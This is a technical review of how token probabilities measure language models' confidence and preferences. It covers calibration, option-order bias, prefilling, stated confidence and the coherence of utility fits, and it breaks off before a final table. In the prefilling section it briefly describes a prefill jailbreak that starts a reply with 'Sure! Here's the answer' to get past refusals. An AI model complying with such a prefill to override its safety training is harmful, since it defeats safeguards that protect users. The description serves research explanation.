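Rewording can change a model's answers a lot, as Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit showed with film reviews, but not every change matters. Alzahrani and colleagues removed the name of the subject from the instructions for MMLU, and in another test ended the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:". The ranking of their 11 models hardly changed. Reordering the options had a larger effect, and on a small set of questions Yi 6B fell from third place to ninth. Even when the ranking is stable, the probabilities on individual questions may change, because the changes can roughly cancel out or affect all the models alike.

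To measure the instability itself, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, define three properties of a confidence score:

- **Robustness** means that the score for an answer stays the same when the prompt has a different wording but the same meaning.
- **Stability** means that answers with the same meaning get the same score.
- **Sensitivity** means that answers with different meanings get different scores.

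Robustness is 1 minus the standard deviation of the score across several wordings of a prompt, averaged over all questions. If three wordings give .95, .90 and .70, the standard deviation is about .11 and the robustness is .89. That makes the method look more robust than it is, since the confidence moved by .25 between two prompts that mean the same. A score between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above .5, so the lowest possible robustness is .5.

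Xia and colleagues tested five ways of measuring confidence, including token probabilities, on nine models and four sets of questions with free-form answers. Methods that did well at calibration or at ranking right answers above wrong ones often failed on robustness or sensitivity. The questions had no lettered options, so the results apply only indirectly to option probabilities.

A simulation shows how a score can pass the usual tests without responding to the answer. Each simulated question has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and harder questions get fewer right answers. One score is the chance of a right answer at that difficulty, so right and wrong answers to the same question get the same score. Its calibration error is .01 and its AUROC is .83, but its sensitivity is 0.

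This makes the calibration results for chat models harder to interpret. GPT-4o's AUROC in Plaut and colleagues' comparison was .842, about the same as that of this score, which depends only on how hard each question is. GPT-4o's probabilities may still depend on the options, and real exams may have a different mix of difficulties from the simulation. But a good AUROC over many questions can come from recognising easy questions, so it is weak evidence that the model's confidence depends on the particular option it chose.

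The usual remedy for sensitivity to wording is to ask the question in many ways and average. This works well for effects that differ from one wording to the next. If rewording a question typically shifts the log-odds gap by .8 in either direction, and the shifts are independent, the average over 16 wordings has a typical error of .8/√16, or .2. Averaging over orders works even better for the letters, because every option gets every letter equally often and the pull cancels exactly, provided that one averages log-odds and the pull is the same in every order. (Buchanan and Foster's test with identical investments shows whether any pull remains.)

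Averaging over more versions doesn't reduce an effect that they all share. If every prompt calls a country "U.S. of A." and the model scores the full text, that name lowers the country's probability in all of them. If the poem about the sea was the more likely choice before reward training, perhaps because people write about the sea more often, it will probably remain so in every order and paraphrase. The average is also still relative to the options in the list. To find such effects, researchers have to change what the versions have in common, by describing the options differently, replacing the alternatives or asking about each option on its own.

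## Comparing the score with what the model writes and says

Researchers use reordering and rewording to compare an option probability with others from the same model. They can also compare it with the answer the model writes when it can write freely, and with the confidence it reports when asked.

### The first token and the written answer

Reading the probabilities of the option letters in one pass works well only if the reply would start with a letter. Chat models often start with a word such as "Sure", or with a refusal. Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of .93, C .03, A .02, and B and D .01 each. Only 7% of replies would start with a letter, and among those C leads with a renormalised probability of .43. But if 90% of the replies that start with "Sure" go on to answer A, the written answer is A with a probability of .02 + .93 × .90, or about .86.

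Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the top-ranked letter and the written answer differ. They gave six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 opinion-survey questions, each with the options in ten different orders. They trained a classifier on hand-labelled replies to identify the written answers, and it classified about 99% of the test replies correctly. The mismatch rate fell with model size, from 66.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

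Refusals caused much of the mismatch. The smallest Llama 2 refused about half of the questions, while its first-token probabilities still ranked one answer letter above the others. But many mismatches remained among the questions the models did answer. Telling the models more firmly to start with a letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six.

Showing the models an example of the format often made the mismatch between their first-token probabilities and their written answers worse. The example had placeholder options ("Option 1", "Option 2") and ended in "Answer: C". With this example, the first-token probabilities of Llama 2 70B favoured C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt just told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. Solved examples are a sensible way to teach the format of an exam, but an opinion question has no correct answer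 to put in the example, so researchers may end up recording the letter they chose for it as the model's opinion.

Written answers also changed less when the options changed places, for five of the six models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that refuses a question in every order is perfectly consistent. A follow-up by most of the same researchers, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, is more convincing because it used exam questions from MMLU, which models refuse less often. In the last two columns, 0 means that the model gave the same answer in every order, and 1 could mean an even split between two answers:

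| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy: first token | Accuracy: written | Inconsistency: first token | Inconsistency: written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | .52 | .52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | .96 | .62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | .68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | .87 | .56 |

For the two models with a mismatch above 50%, the written answers showed less letter bias than even the first-token answers corrected with Zheng and colleagues' method. This makes sense because the correction can remove bias toward a letter but can't recover an answer that the model gives only after an opening word like "Sure".

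Mistral 7B usually starts its answer with a letter, and the two methods work about equally well for it. Some of the instability in the earlier perturbation experiments may therefore come from reading the answer in the wrong place. The models tested here are old and small, and the mismatch shrinks as models get better at following instructions, so it is probably smaller for current models. Researchers can check for a mismatch with little effort by having the model write out its answers to a sample of the questions.

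### Starting the reply for the model

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which the first token can mislead. In misalignment, the most probable token is not an option letter but something else, such as "Sure". In misinterpretation, the token is a valid option letter but is not used to name an option. For example, the reply "A possible answer could be C" starts with the token "A", so a program that reads only the first token records A instead of C.

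Misinterpretation is the harder failure to notice, because the total probability on the letters can still be high when it happens. It may also add to the bias towards the letter A in English prompts, though it can't explain why some models favour C or D.

Their remedy is to write the beginning of the reply themselves, which is called prefilling. They put "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" at the start of the model's turn. The model continues from these words as if it had already written them, and a letter is now the natural next token. They tested this on eight chat models and 14 benchmarks. Average accuracy rose for every model, by between 1.8 and 25.9 percentage points. These are the results on MMLU for four of the models, before and after prefilling:

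| Model | Top token is an option letter | Accuracy, comparing only the letters | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% → 99.3% | 63.1% → 68.4% | .206 → .129 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9% → 97.0% | 68.9% → 69.1% | .246 → .213 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% → 61.9% | 65.1% → 66.0% | .173 → .164 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% → 41.2% | 76.4% → 79.7% | .187 → .167 |

Without prefilling, Llama 3.1 8B would have started its answer with something other than a letter on nine questions out of ten, yet its top-ranked letter was correct 63% of the time. Even improbable letters can evidently carry a good deal of information about the answer. Prefilling doesn't guarantee that a model will write a letter, as Phi-4 shows.

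The gains were not universal. On Moral Stories, a benchmark of moral choices, Gemma 7B's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 64.3%. Cappelletti and colleagues also compared prefilled answers with freely written ones and found similar accuracy, but methods with similar accuracy can still give different answers. Mistral 7B scored almost the same with both methods in the table before this one, although the methods gave different answers to a tenth of the questions.

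Prefilling has another drawback when researchers are measuring preferences. The technique comes from an attack on safety training, in which a user starts the reply with something like "Sure! Here's the answer" so that the model continues instead of refusing. A prefilled option probability therefore shows what the model would choose if it didn't refuse. That is usually what researchers want to know on an exam. But if a model refuses half of all opinion questions, the probability describes a choice it often wouldn't make, and its tendency to refuse may be more stable than that choice.

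### Option probability and stated confidence

A model can also state its confidence in words or numbers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that, on questions about trivia, science and common misconceptions, chat models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their conditional probabilities. Later studies disagree, partly because they use different measures.

The clearest result in favour of option probabilities comes from Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. They gave nine models 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing exam. The prompt asked for a reply in a fixed form, "The correct answer is", followed by a letter and then a confidence from 0 to 100. Each reply thus provided both a selected-option probability and a stated confidence for the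 same answer. The AUROCs were:

| Model | Stated confidence | Option probability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | .51 | .71 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .52 | .70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .56 | .73 |
| Gemma 2 27B | .56 | .76 |
| Phi-3 Medium | .57 | .76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .58 | .84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .60 | .74 |
| GPT-4 | .61 | .82 |
| GPT-4o | .70 | .87 |

The option probability ranked right answers above wrong ones better in all nine models. Take Llama 3.1 70B. With the best threshold for its option probability, 96% of the answers above the threshold were right and 59% of those below. With the best threshold for its stated confidence, the figures were 82% and 58%. (The researchers chose both thresholds on the same questions they used to measure the accuracy, so the figures are a little flattering.)

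Stated confidence did badly partly because it hardly varied. The models almost always gave a multiple of five above 80, and the median for GPT-3.5 was 100. Suppose a model states 100 for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, and 90 for the rest. If we pair each right answer with each wrong one, the right answer has the higher stated confidence in .9 × .2 = 18% of pairs, and 74% of pairs are ties. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of .55. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* reports the same problem in a newer model, Qwen3 32B, which used only eight different values over a set of film reviews. The model also assigns probabilities to the tokens in a stated "95", but the user sees only the number.

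The medical study shows a smaller difference in calibration. GPT-4o's Brier score was .09 with option probabilities and .10 with stated confidence. Most models were overconfident on both measures, and some of the larger models had a lower calibration error with stated confidence than with option probabilities.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, compared the two in GPT-4o mini on 7,870 questions from nine subjects in MMLU-Pro. They asked each question ten times, took the most common answer, and used the median of each confidence measure. They also tried five wordings of the prompt. Five of the subjects show the range of results with the first wording:

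| Subject | Accuracy | Brier: stated | Brier: option | Calibration error: stated | Calibration error: option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 80.5% | .168 | .180 | .135 | .151 |
| Mathematics | 73.7% | .225 | .242 | .204 | .194 |
| History | 58.7% | .318 | .390 | .279 | .454 |
| Engineering | 39.0% | .465 | .456 | .492 | .303 |
| Law | 38.8% | .459 | .553 | .472 | .255 |

Zong and colleagues call the two measures comparable. The Brier scores support this in most subjects, where stated confidence did slightly better, but the calibration errors differ widely in history, engineering and law.

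The law figures also have a problem, because two of them can't both be correct for the same set of answers. With another wording of the prompt, the option probability has a calibration error of .246 and a Brier score of .572, with 39% of answers right. The Brier score consists mainly of the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, which can add up to at most .246, and the variation between right and wrong answers, which is at most .39 × .61, or .24. Differences inside the ten bins can add about .05. The total is therefore at most .54, below the reported .572. These figures are not a sound basis for concluding that option probabilities are the better calibrated measure in law.

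The study doesn't report AUROC, so it doesn't contradict the medical result, which concerns ranking.

Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, compared the measures on a task without an answer key. They had GPT-4o mini rate the quality of 96,800 journal articles from 1 to 4, and checked the ratings against the average score of the authors' departments in a national assessment. If the model gave "3" a probability of .6 and "4" a probability of .4, they recorded the weighted average, 3.4. These averages correlated slightly better with the departments' scores than the single ratings did. Asking the model for a table of percentages made the correlation substantially worse. So here, too, the token probabilities contained some information that the model's stated percentages didn't capture well. The departmental average is only a rough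 proxy for an article's quality, and questions of taste usually have no such proxy.

### The same answer in a different context

Each of these comparisons measured the token probability in one context. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that the choice of context can change which measure performs better. They tested five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for 20 settings in total. The models answered in free text, not with letters. For each question, they kept the model's answer, its stated confidence and the judgement of whether the answer was right the same, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured the answer's probability.

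The score was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that long answers had no disadvantage. The researchers measured it in three contexts:

- In the bare context, the user's turn contains the question and "Answer:", and the model's turn starts with the answer.
- In the "Answer:" context, the user's turn contains only the question, and the word "Answer:" moves to the model's turn.
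- In the "Guess:" context, the user's turn asks for a short best guess and the probability that it is right, and the model's turn starts with "Guess:". The models had originally produced their answers in this context.

The averages over the 20 settings were:

| Measure | Mean score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, bare | .149 | .568 | .309 |
| Token probability, "Guess:" | .732 | .757 | .308 |
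| Stated confidence | – | .702 | .433 |

The token probability had an AUROC of .549 in the "Answer:" context, where stated confidence was clearly better at ranking answers. In the "Guess:" context, the token probability was better. Which of the two was better changed between contexts in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only cases where the 95% intervals excluded a tie in both contexts. It also changed in 8 settings when the measure was calibration error. The token probability ranked answers better in the "Guess:" context in all 20 settings.

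The calibration errors were nearly equal in the two contexts, but mostly in opposite directions. In the bare context, the average token probability was below the accuracy in 18 settings, and in the "Guess:" context it was above the accuracy in all 20.

Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. With "Answer:" at the start of the model's turn, adding this instruction raised the AUROC from .549 to .722. Asking for a probability as well did not improve it further. The instruction probably helped because a chat model would normally answer a bare question with a sentence. Without the instruction, the probability of a one-word answer depends heavily on how likely the model is to be brief, which has little to do with whether the answer is right.

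Kim and Kang also tested whether the "Guess:" context gives a higher AUROC only because the answers came from it. They repeated the test with answers that the models had produced under the short-guess instruction alone. The AUROC was highest in the prompt that had produced the answers (.775), but it was still much higher in the "Guess:" context (.730) than in the bare one (.573). The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, but smaller and less regular in base models.

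When the models chose among four lettered options on two of the question sets, changing the context moved the difference in AUROC between the two measures by only .043 on average and never changed which measure scored higher. But the bare prompt in this test already told the model to give only a letter. In free text, the shift from a prompt with a short-answer instruction to the "Guess:" context was also small, at .050. The multiple-choice test therefore shows that asking for a confidence makes little difference once the prompt fixes the format. It doesn't rule out a larger effect from the format instruction itself, like the one in free text. Qwen3.5 9B was an exception, with AUROC shifts of .173 and .122.

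These results make it hard to talk about "the model's confidence" in an answer without specifying the prompt. A change of scale alone can't raise AUROC from .568 to .757, so which answers rank as more doubtful must depend on the context.

The model may have a single underlying confidence that the bare context measures badly. When there is an answer key, the other context's higher AUROC is a good reason to prefer it. Kim and Kang recommend measuring the score in the prompt where someone will use it, since no context is neutral. Preferences have no answer key, so if two prompts rank a model's preferences differently, the researcher needs a reason other than AUROC to trust one of them.

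Stated confidence also depends on context. When the researchers supplied an answer and had the model write only the probability, it gave a right answer only .056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. It gave the standard name for a correct answer .114 more than a listed, equally correct alternative name, so the wording of an answer could affect stated confidence about twice as much as its correctness.

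### A likely reply and a likely event

Questions about chance show most clearly what a token probability leaves out. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to roll a six-sided die, flip a coin, pick a card and so on, and to reply only with the result. They asked five times with each wording and averaged the probability of the reply. For GPT-4.1, some of the results were:

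| Prompt | Probability of each outcome by chance | Reply's probability | With "fair" or "uniformly at random" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | .5 | 1.0 | .999 |
| Roll a die | .167 | .96 | .924 |
| Pick a playing card | .019 | .4 | .13 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | .026 | .66 | .2 |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek both "rolled" a 4 every time, though both could explain the correct probabilities in conversation. As with Wagner and Abend's biased coin, the .96 is how likely the model is to give that reply, not how likely the event is.

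With the plain wording, DeepSeek answered 4 all five times, although its average probability for the 4 was only .3. If the probability were .3 each time, this would happen in about one of every 400 sets of five replies. DeepSeek's numbers may not be simple next-token probabilities taken at the same point in each reply, so GPT-4.1's are the better illustration.

Toney-Wails and Wails treat the mismatch as a failure, because a model that simulates dice ought to produce each number equally often. That is fair for simulations, but the mismatch is less clearly a fault when a model has to give one example of a roll, since any number will do.

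The die example shows that a model can give .92 to one of six options that are equivalent for the prompt's purposes. If the options had been six charities, the same probability would look like a strong moral conviction. People have favourite numbers too, and a habit that persists when the prompt is reworded may count as a minimal kind of preference. But the size of the probability doesn't show whether anything about the option is a reason to choose it.

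### Access to the probabilities

Whether outside researchers can read token probabilities depends on the model as well as the company. In 2025, Toney-Wails and Wails received the 20 most likely tokens at each position from both OpenAI and DeepSeek, but Thelwall and Yang give ChatGPT's maximum as five. In 2026, Zong and colleagues could read the probabilities for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini but not for the newer GPT-5 mini, and they could not get any for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite through the service they used. By September 2026, commercial providers were increasingly withholding token probabilities, according to *Single-Query Black-Box Calibration Auditing via Logit Bias* (Plaud and colleagues, 2026).

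A list of 20 tokens is usually enough for lettered options, even when the vocabulary has 200,000 or more. In *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, Sneiderman (2026) collected up to about 99,000 probabilities per position from four open models, then cut the lists to different lengths. On multiple-choice questions, the calibration error was the same for all lists of five or more tokens. In open-ended text, cutting the list to 20 removed more than 1% of the probability for about one token in five.

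*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* studies the same question for four-option exams and adds a mathematical limit on how much the cut can change a renormalised probability. A simple limit of this kind is that, if an option is missing from the list, the leading option's renormalised probability rises by at most the missing option's share of the four letters' total. In the earlier four-option example, where D had .04, losing D would raise A from .69 to .73. A list of 20 tokens would always include D, because the tokens other than the four letters share only .30, so at most seven of them can be as likely as D.

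The cut matters more for log-odds gaps, which researchers need in order to correct for a model's bias toward a letter. Suppose A has a probability of .98, B is missing from the list, and the last token on the list has .0001. Then the gap is at least ln(.98/.0001), or 9.2, but it could be 10 or 15. Averaging this gap with the one from the reversed order therefore doesn't give an exact result. The problem is worst for the models with the strongest letter bias.

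Plaud and colleagues offer a partial workaround for interfaces that don't return probabilities. Some of these interfaces still let users add a number to a token's logit, a setting called logit bias. With two options, A and B, and a temperature of zero, a researcher can subtract 2.2 from A's logit and see whether the model still picks A. If it does, A's log-odds over B were above 2.2, and its renormalised probability was above .90. One query per question tests one such threshold exactly, and more queries can narrow down the log-odds.

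## Consistency of choices that have no correct answer

A choice between receiving a kayak and a pet parrot has no correct answer, but researchers can still check whether a model's choices are consistent with each other. A stable preference limits what the model should choose in other comparisons.

### From forced choices to a utility scale

Mazeika and colleagues gave their forced-choice prompts to 18 open and 5 commercial models. The prompts covered 500 events, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1, ran it ten more times with the options swapped, and pooled the answers. If a model picks the kayak nine times in one order and five times in the other, the kayak's choice frequency is .70.

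They then fitted the random utility model described earlier, by finding the utilities that make the observed choices most likely. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simpler version that is easier to follow by hand. Every item's utility varies with a standard deviation of 1, so

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √2)

Suppose a model picks X over Y 84% of the time, and Y over Z 84% of the time. Since Φ(1) is .84, each gap in utility must be about 1.41. X is then 2.83 above Z, so the formula predicts that the model picks X over Z 98% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, no set of utilities can reproduce all three frequencies. Mazeika and colleagues use a version that gives every event its own variance. It allows any frequency above 84% for X over Z, but it also rules out 60%.

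The two studies get their choice frequencies from different sources. Mazeika and colleagues counted sampled answers, even for open models whose probabilities they could have read. They did use token probabilities when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the vote shares that a simulated citizens' assembly gave to A and B. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* fits its utilities to renormalised token probabilities from 12,500 comparisons among 500 items. One pass through the model gives the exact probability for a prompt, whereas an estimate from ten samples is typically off by .14 when the true probability is .70. But the second study randomises the order of the options instead of showing each pair in both orders, so the model's bias toward a letter remains in each comparison.

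Mazeika and colleagues report that coherence rises with capability, measured by accuracy on MMLU. In more capable models, the fitted utilities better predicted the model's choices in comparisons left out of the fit. Preference cycles fell below 1% in the largest models. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities also correlated strongly across seven languages, across several pairs of labels, and when prompts were embedded in software logs.

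If receiving nothing has a utility of −1 and receiving $100 has a utility of 1, a lottery with a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing should have a utility of 0. Larger models' utilities for lotteries came closer to the values expected from this kind of calculation, which suggests that the distances between their utilities are somewhat meaningful, not only their order. Linear probes, which are simple formulas, can also predict an event's utility from the model's internal activity while it processes that event alone. In larger models, the probes explained the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This is better evidence of something stable about an option than any single choice, because the model processes the event without a competing option or answer letter that could affect the result.

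However, part of the rise in coherence may come from the measurement. Suppose a small model has a perfectly consistent ranking but a strong tendency to answer A. Pooling the two orders then gives nearly every event a frequency close to .5, and preferences sampled from those frequencies form cycles almost as often as preferences chosen by coin flip. If this tendency weakens in larger models, their rankings will look more coherent even if the smaller models' rankings were just as consistent. Mazeika and colleagues do find that order effects become rarer as models grow.

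### What pooling the two orders hides

When GPT-4o had to choose between receiving $3,000 and receiving a car, it answered A whichever option was labeled A. In both orders, it chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering A is a way of expressing indifference when the prompt allows no other. As further evidence, they show that pooling the answers from both orders makes the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

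A model biased toward one letter could produce the same pattern without being indifferent between the options. If it answers A in both orders, that shows only that its preference is weaker than its bias toward A. Averaging the two probabilities then hides the preference, as in the earlier example of a strong bias toward A.

Sampling repeatedly doesn't help much. If the pull toward A is 5 in log-odds and the preference is 1.5, all twenty answers will be A in nearly three out of four cases. The better fit from pooling doesn't show which explanation is right either, because pooling also removes a pull that has nothing to do with indifference.

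This matters for the paper's best-known numbers. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. For each country, they fit a curve, U = a ln N + b, to the utility of saving N lives, then find the numbers of lives at which two countries' utilities are equal. If saving ten times as many lives adds only 0.5 to the utility, a utility difference of 0.5 between two countries becomes a ratio of ten to one. The ratio also describes a point of indifference, where a bias toward one answer letter has the most influence on the choice.

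*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries using rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, a hierarchy of countries appeared, much as in the original study. On a five-point scale with a neutral answer, the scores were more uniform. The hierarchy could still reflect a real but slight preference, since a model can easily avoid expressing one by choosing the neutral answer. But "ten to one" is a poor description of a preference that mostly disappears when a neutral answer is available.

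### One ranking or several

A random utility model places all options on one scale and treats inconsistent choices as noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young tested this assumption on seven open models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings, with random labels.

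If all the options have the same kind of noise, choices must satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, a model that picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time must pick X over Z at least 80% of the time. In nearly all cases, the models violated this condition more than one noisy scale could explain, and the violations remained when Chawla and colleagues looked at one wording and one order at a time. OpenAI's GPT-oss 20B, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

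The result is weaker evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' model than it seems. Their model gives each event its own variance, so in this example it requires only that X beat Z at least 70% of the time, the smaller of the two figures. A frequency of 75% would violate the stronger condition but still fit their model, whereas the cycle involving the athlete is inconsistent with both.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer comes from one of several rankings, each internally consistent. Like the rankings of the three characters described earlier, these can produce a cycle when combined. A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking. The effective number of rankings varied a great deal. For Gemma 4 31B, it was one for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes.

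They suggest that the rankings reflect the different values of the people who wrote the training text. The factual tasks make this doubtful as a general explanation. OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five rankings for the populations of American cities, about twice as many as for the moral dilemmas, even though the cities have only one correct order. Some of the rankings may therefore be competing guesses or rules of thumb.

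How consistent a model looks also depends on the test's threshold. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses two standards for choices among violations of seven moral principles. The weaker standard is that the model follows a single ranking of the principles at least half the time in every pair, and the stronger raises this to at least 90% of the time. When each prompt's probabilities are read directly, temperature can change whether a model meets the stronger standard but not the weaker one. For example, a preference of .75 at temperature 1 fails the stronger standard, but the same logits give .90 at temperature 0.5, which passes.

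### Twelve models choosing investments

Buchanan and Foster tested consistency on options whose relevant features they fully controlled. They asked twelve models to choose an annual financial portfolio. The prompt described each portfolio by its expected return (2% to 18%) and its standard deviation (10% to 55%), which measures how widely the returns vary. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", and they took the next token as the model's choice.

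The researchers read the logits of the answer letters in a single pass for the seven open models. They sampled each prompt 20 to 50 times for the GPT and Claude models, and read the first-token probabilities for Gemini in most of the tests. Where a model's bias toward a letter could distort a result, they applied the two-order correction to the log-odds.

They tested six axioms that choices should satisfy if they come from a stable utility:

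- **Completeness:** the model puts all its probability on the listed options.
- **Reflexivity:** two identical portfolios get the same probability.
- **Monotonicity:** a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk is more probable than its rival.
- **Transitivity:** the model's preferences between pairs of portfolios never form a cycle.
- **Continuity:** if one portfolio gradually changes from worse than another to better, the model is indifferent at some point on the way.
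- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** adding a third portfolio that is worse than both others on return and risk leaves the odds between those two unchanged.

Each index runs from 0 to 1. All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The other results were:

| Model | Completeness | Identical options | Transitivity | Dominated third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | .001 | .983 | .322 |
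| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | .014 | .957 | .644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | .000 | .968 | .122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | .088 | .994 | .824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .996 | .797 | .986 | .327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .902 | .836 | .994 | .920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .758 | .269 | 1.000 | .763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | .970 | .072 | .857 | .498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | .964 | .000 | 1.000 | .503 |
| GPT-4o | .998 | .009 | 1.000 | .301 |
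| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | .008 | 1.000 | .586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | .000 | .987 | .802 |

The index for identical options is twice the smaller letter's share of the probability. The best score, .836, corresponds to a split of 58 to 42, and a score of .000 means one letter has almost all of the probability. The index for the dominated third option depends on how much the log-odds between the first two portfolios change. A score of .920 means the odds change by a factor of about 1.2, and .122 means a factor of about 15, enough to turn an even split into 94 to 6.

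The transitivity scores are high compared with chance, which is .5 because the test includes only triples in which the model chose A over B and B over C. Claude 4.5 Haiku's lower score may partly reflect sampling, because 25 answers can easily misidentify the preferred option when two are nearly tied. But transitivity is also easy to achieve here, because any fixed formula applied to each portfolio's two numbers will rank portfolios without cycles, even one that ignores risk and picks the higher return.

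The models did take risk into account. Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. All twelve models had a positive β, from about .003 to .011. Take a portfolio that returns 8% with a standard deviation of 20%, and another that returns 12% with one of 35%. A model with a β below .0044 prefers the second and a model with a higher β prefers the first, so the twelve models would not all make the same choice.

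### Stable order, unstable strength

Buchanan and Foster distinguish the order of a model's preferences, which is relatively stable, from their intensity, which isn't. The instability is visible only when the model is nearly indifferent. Suppose adding a poor third option shifts the log-odds between the first two by 2.7, roughly as it does for Gemma 4. A log-odds preference of 6.1 shrinks to 3.4 at worst, which is still a probability of .97. A preference of .4 can fall to −2.3, which lowers the probability of the initially preferred option from .60 to .09.

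Their results for position follow this pattern. They counted how often position determined the choice, meaning that one of the seven open models picked the same place in the list in both orders. This happened in none of 1,260 comparisons when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, in 14% when a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% when the two portfolios had the same fitted utility. The paper also states that position bias has no economic consequence because it appears only between identical portfolios, but the 14% result contradicts this.

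These data also bear on whether "always A" expresses indifference. With identical portfolios, Gemma 4's score implies a pull of more than 10 in log-odds towards one letter, but its average pull was only about 0.6 across the menus where return and risk conflicted. Six of the seven open models had a stronger pull on identical portfolios than on these menus, although pulls in opposite directions may partly cancel in the averages. A stronger pull between identical portfolios fits Mazeika and colleagues' explanation, indifference, better than it fits a constant letter bias. Both may contribute, since position also decided some choices between portfolios that the models didn't value equally.

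The scores for the dominated third option need careful interpretation because they depend on the size of a model's logits. In Gemma 4, one extra percentage point of return adds about 1.5 to a portfolio's log-odds, but in Llama 3.1 8B it adds .04. Gemma 4's shift of 2.7 is therefore equivalent to less than 2 points of return, while Llama's shift of .16 is equivalent to about 4. By this rough calculation, the third option disturbs Llama more than Gemma, relative to each model's own preferences, even though Llama has the best score and Gemma the worst.

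Buchanan and Foster attribute the weak scores to sensitivity to position. They say the index for identical options and the index for the third option are strongly related, but the correlation across the twelve models in the table is only about .24. Among the open models, the size of the logits better predicts the score for the third option.

Rewording the prompt can even change the order of a model's preferences. Llama 3.1 8B had a β of .0091 with the main prompt and .00015 when the prompt presented the same numbers in a compact format. For the two portfolios above, the probability of choosing the safer one, calculated from the fitted utilities, is .54 with the first prompt and .48 with the second. This difference would be hard to notice at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 the model would switch from always picking the safer portfolio to always picking the riskier one. Most of the other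 open models had steadier risk attitudes, and Gemma 4's β stayed between .0044 and .0050.

Fine-tuning could install a chosen risk attitude. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B so that the log-odds between portfolios matched a utility with a β of .0001 in one copy and .0045 in the other. On new menus, the measured values were .000087 and .00456. (The paper places both targets inside the 95% confidence intervals, but its standard errors put them just outside. The difference is too small to matter in practice.)

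The method recovered preferences that the researchers had instilled through training, which is a useful check on it. Training on the utility alone didn't remove the sensitivity to a third option, with scores of .355 and .587. When the training also penalised that sensitivity, the scores rose to .948 and .800. The test menus came from the same kind of prompt as the training menus, so the results don't show whether the new attitude to risk would carry over to other areas, such as medical decisions.

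### Seven steps from worse to better

Ajayi and colleagues' test of weaker and stronger versions used 100 seven-step ladders, each with an original statement in the middle. The steps change quality rather than quantity, for example from a poor generator to an excellent one, not from one generator to five.

A model compared every step with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder, ten times in each order. For each ladder and outside statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates. A curve is strictly monotone if the win rate never falls from one step to the next:

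p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

One reversal anywhere makes the curve fail. Each model produces 3,000 curves, and its score is the share that pass. GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The table also gives three other measures, explained below:

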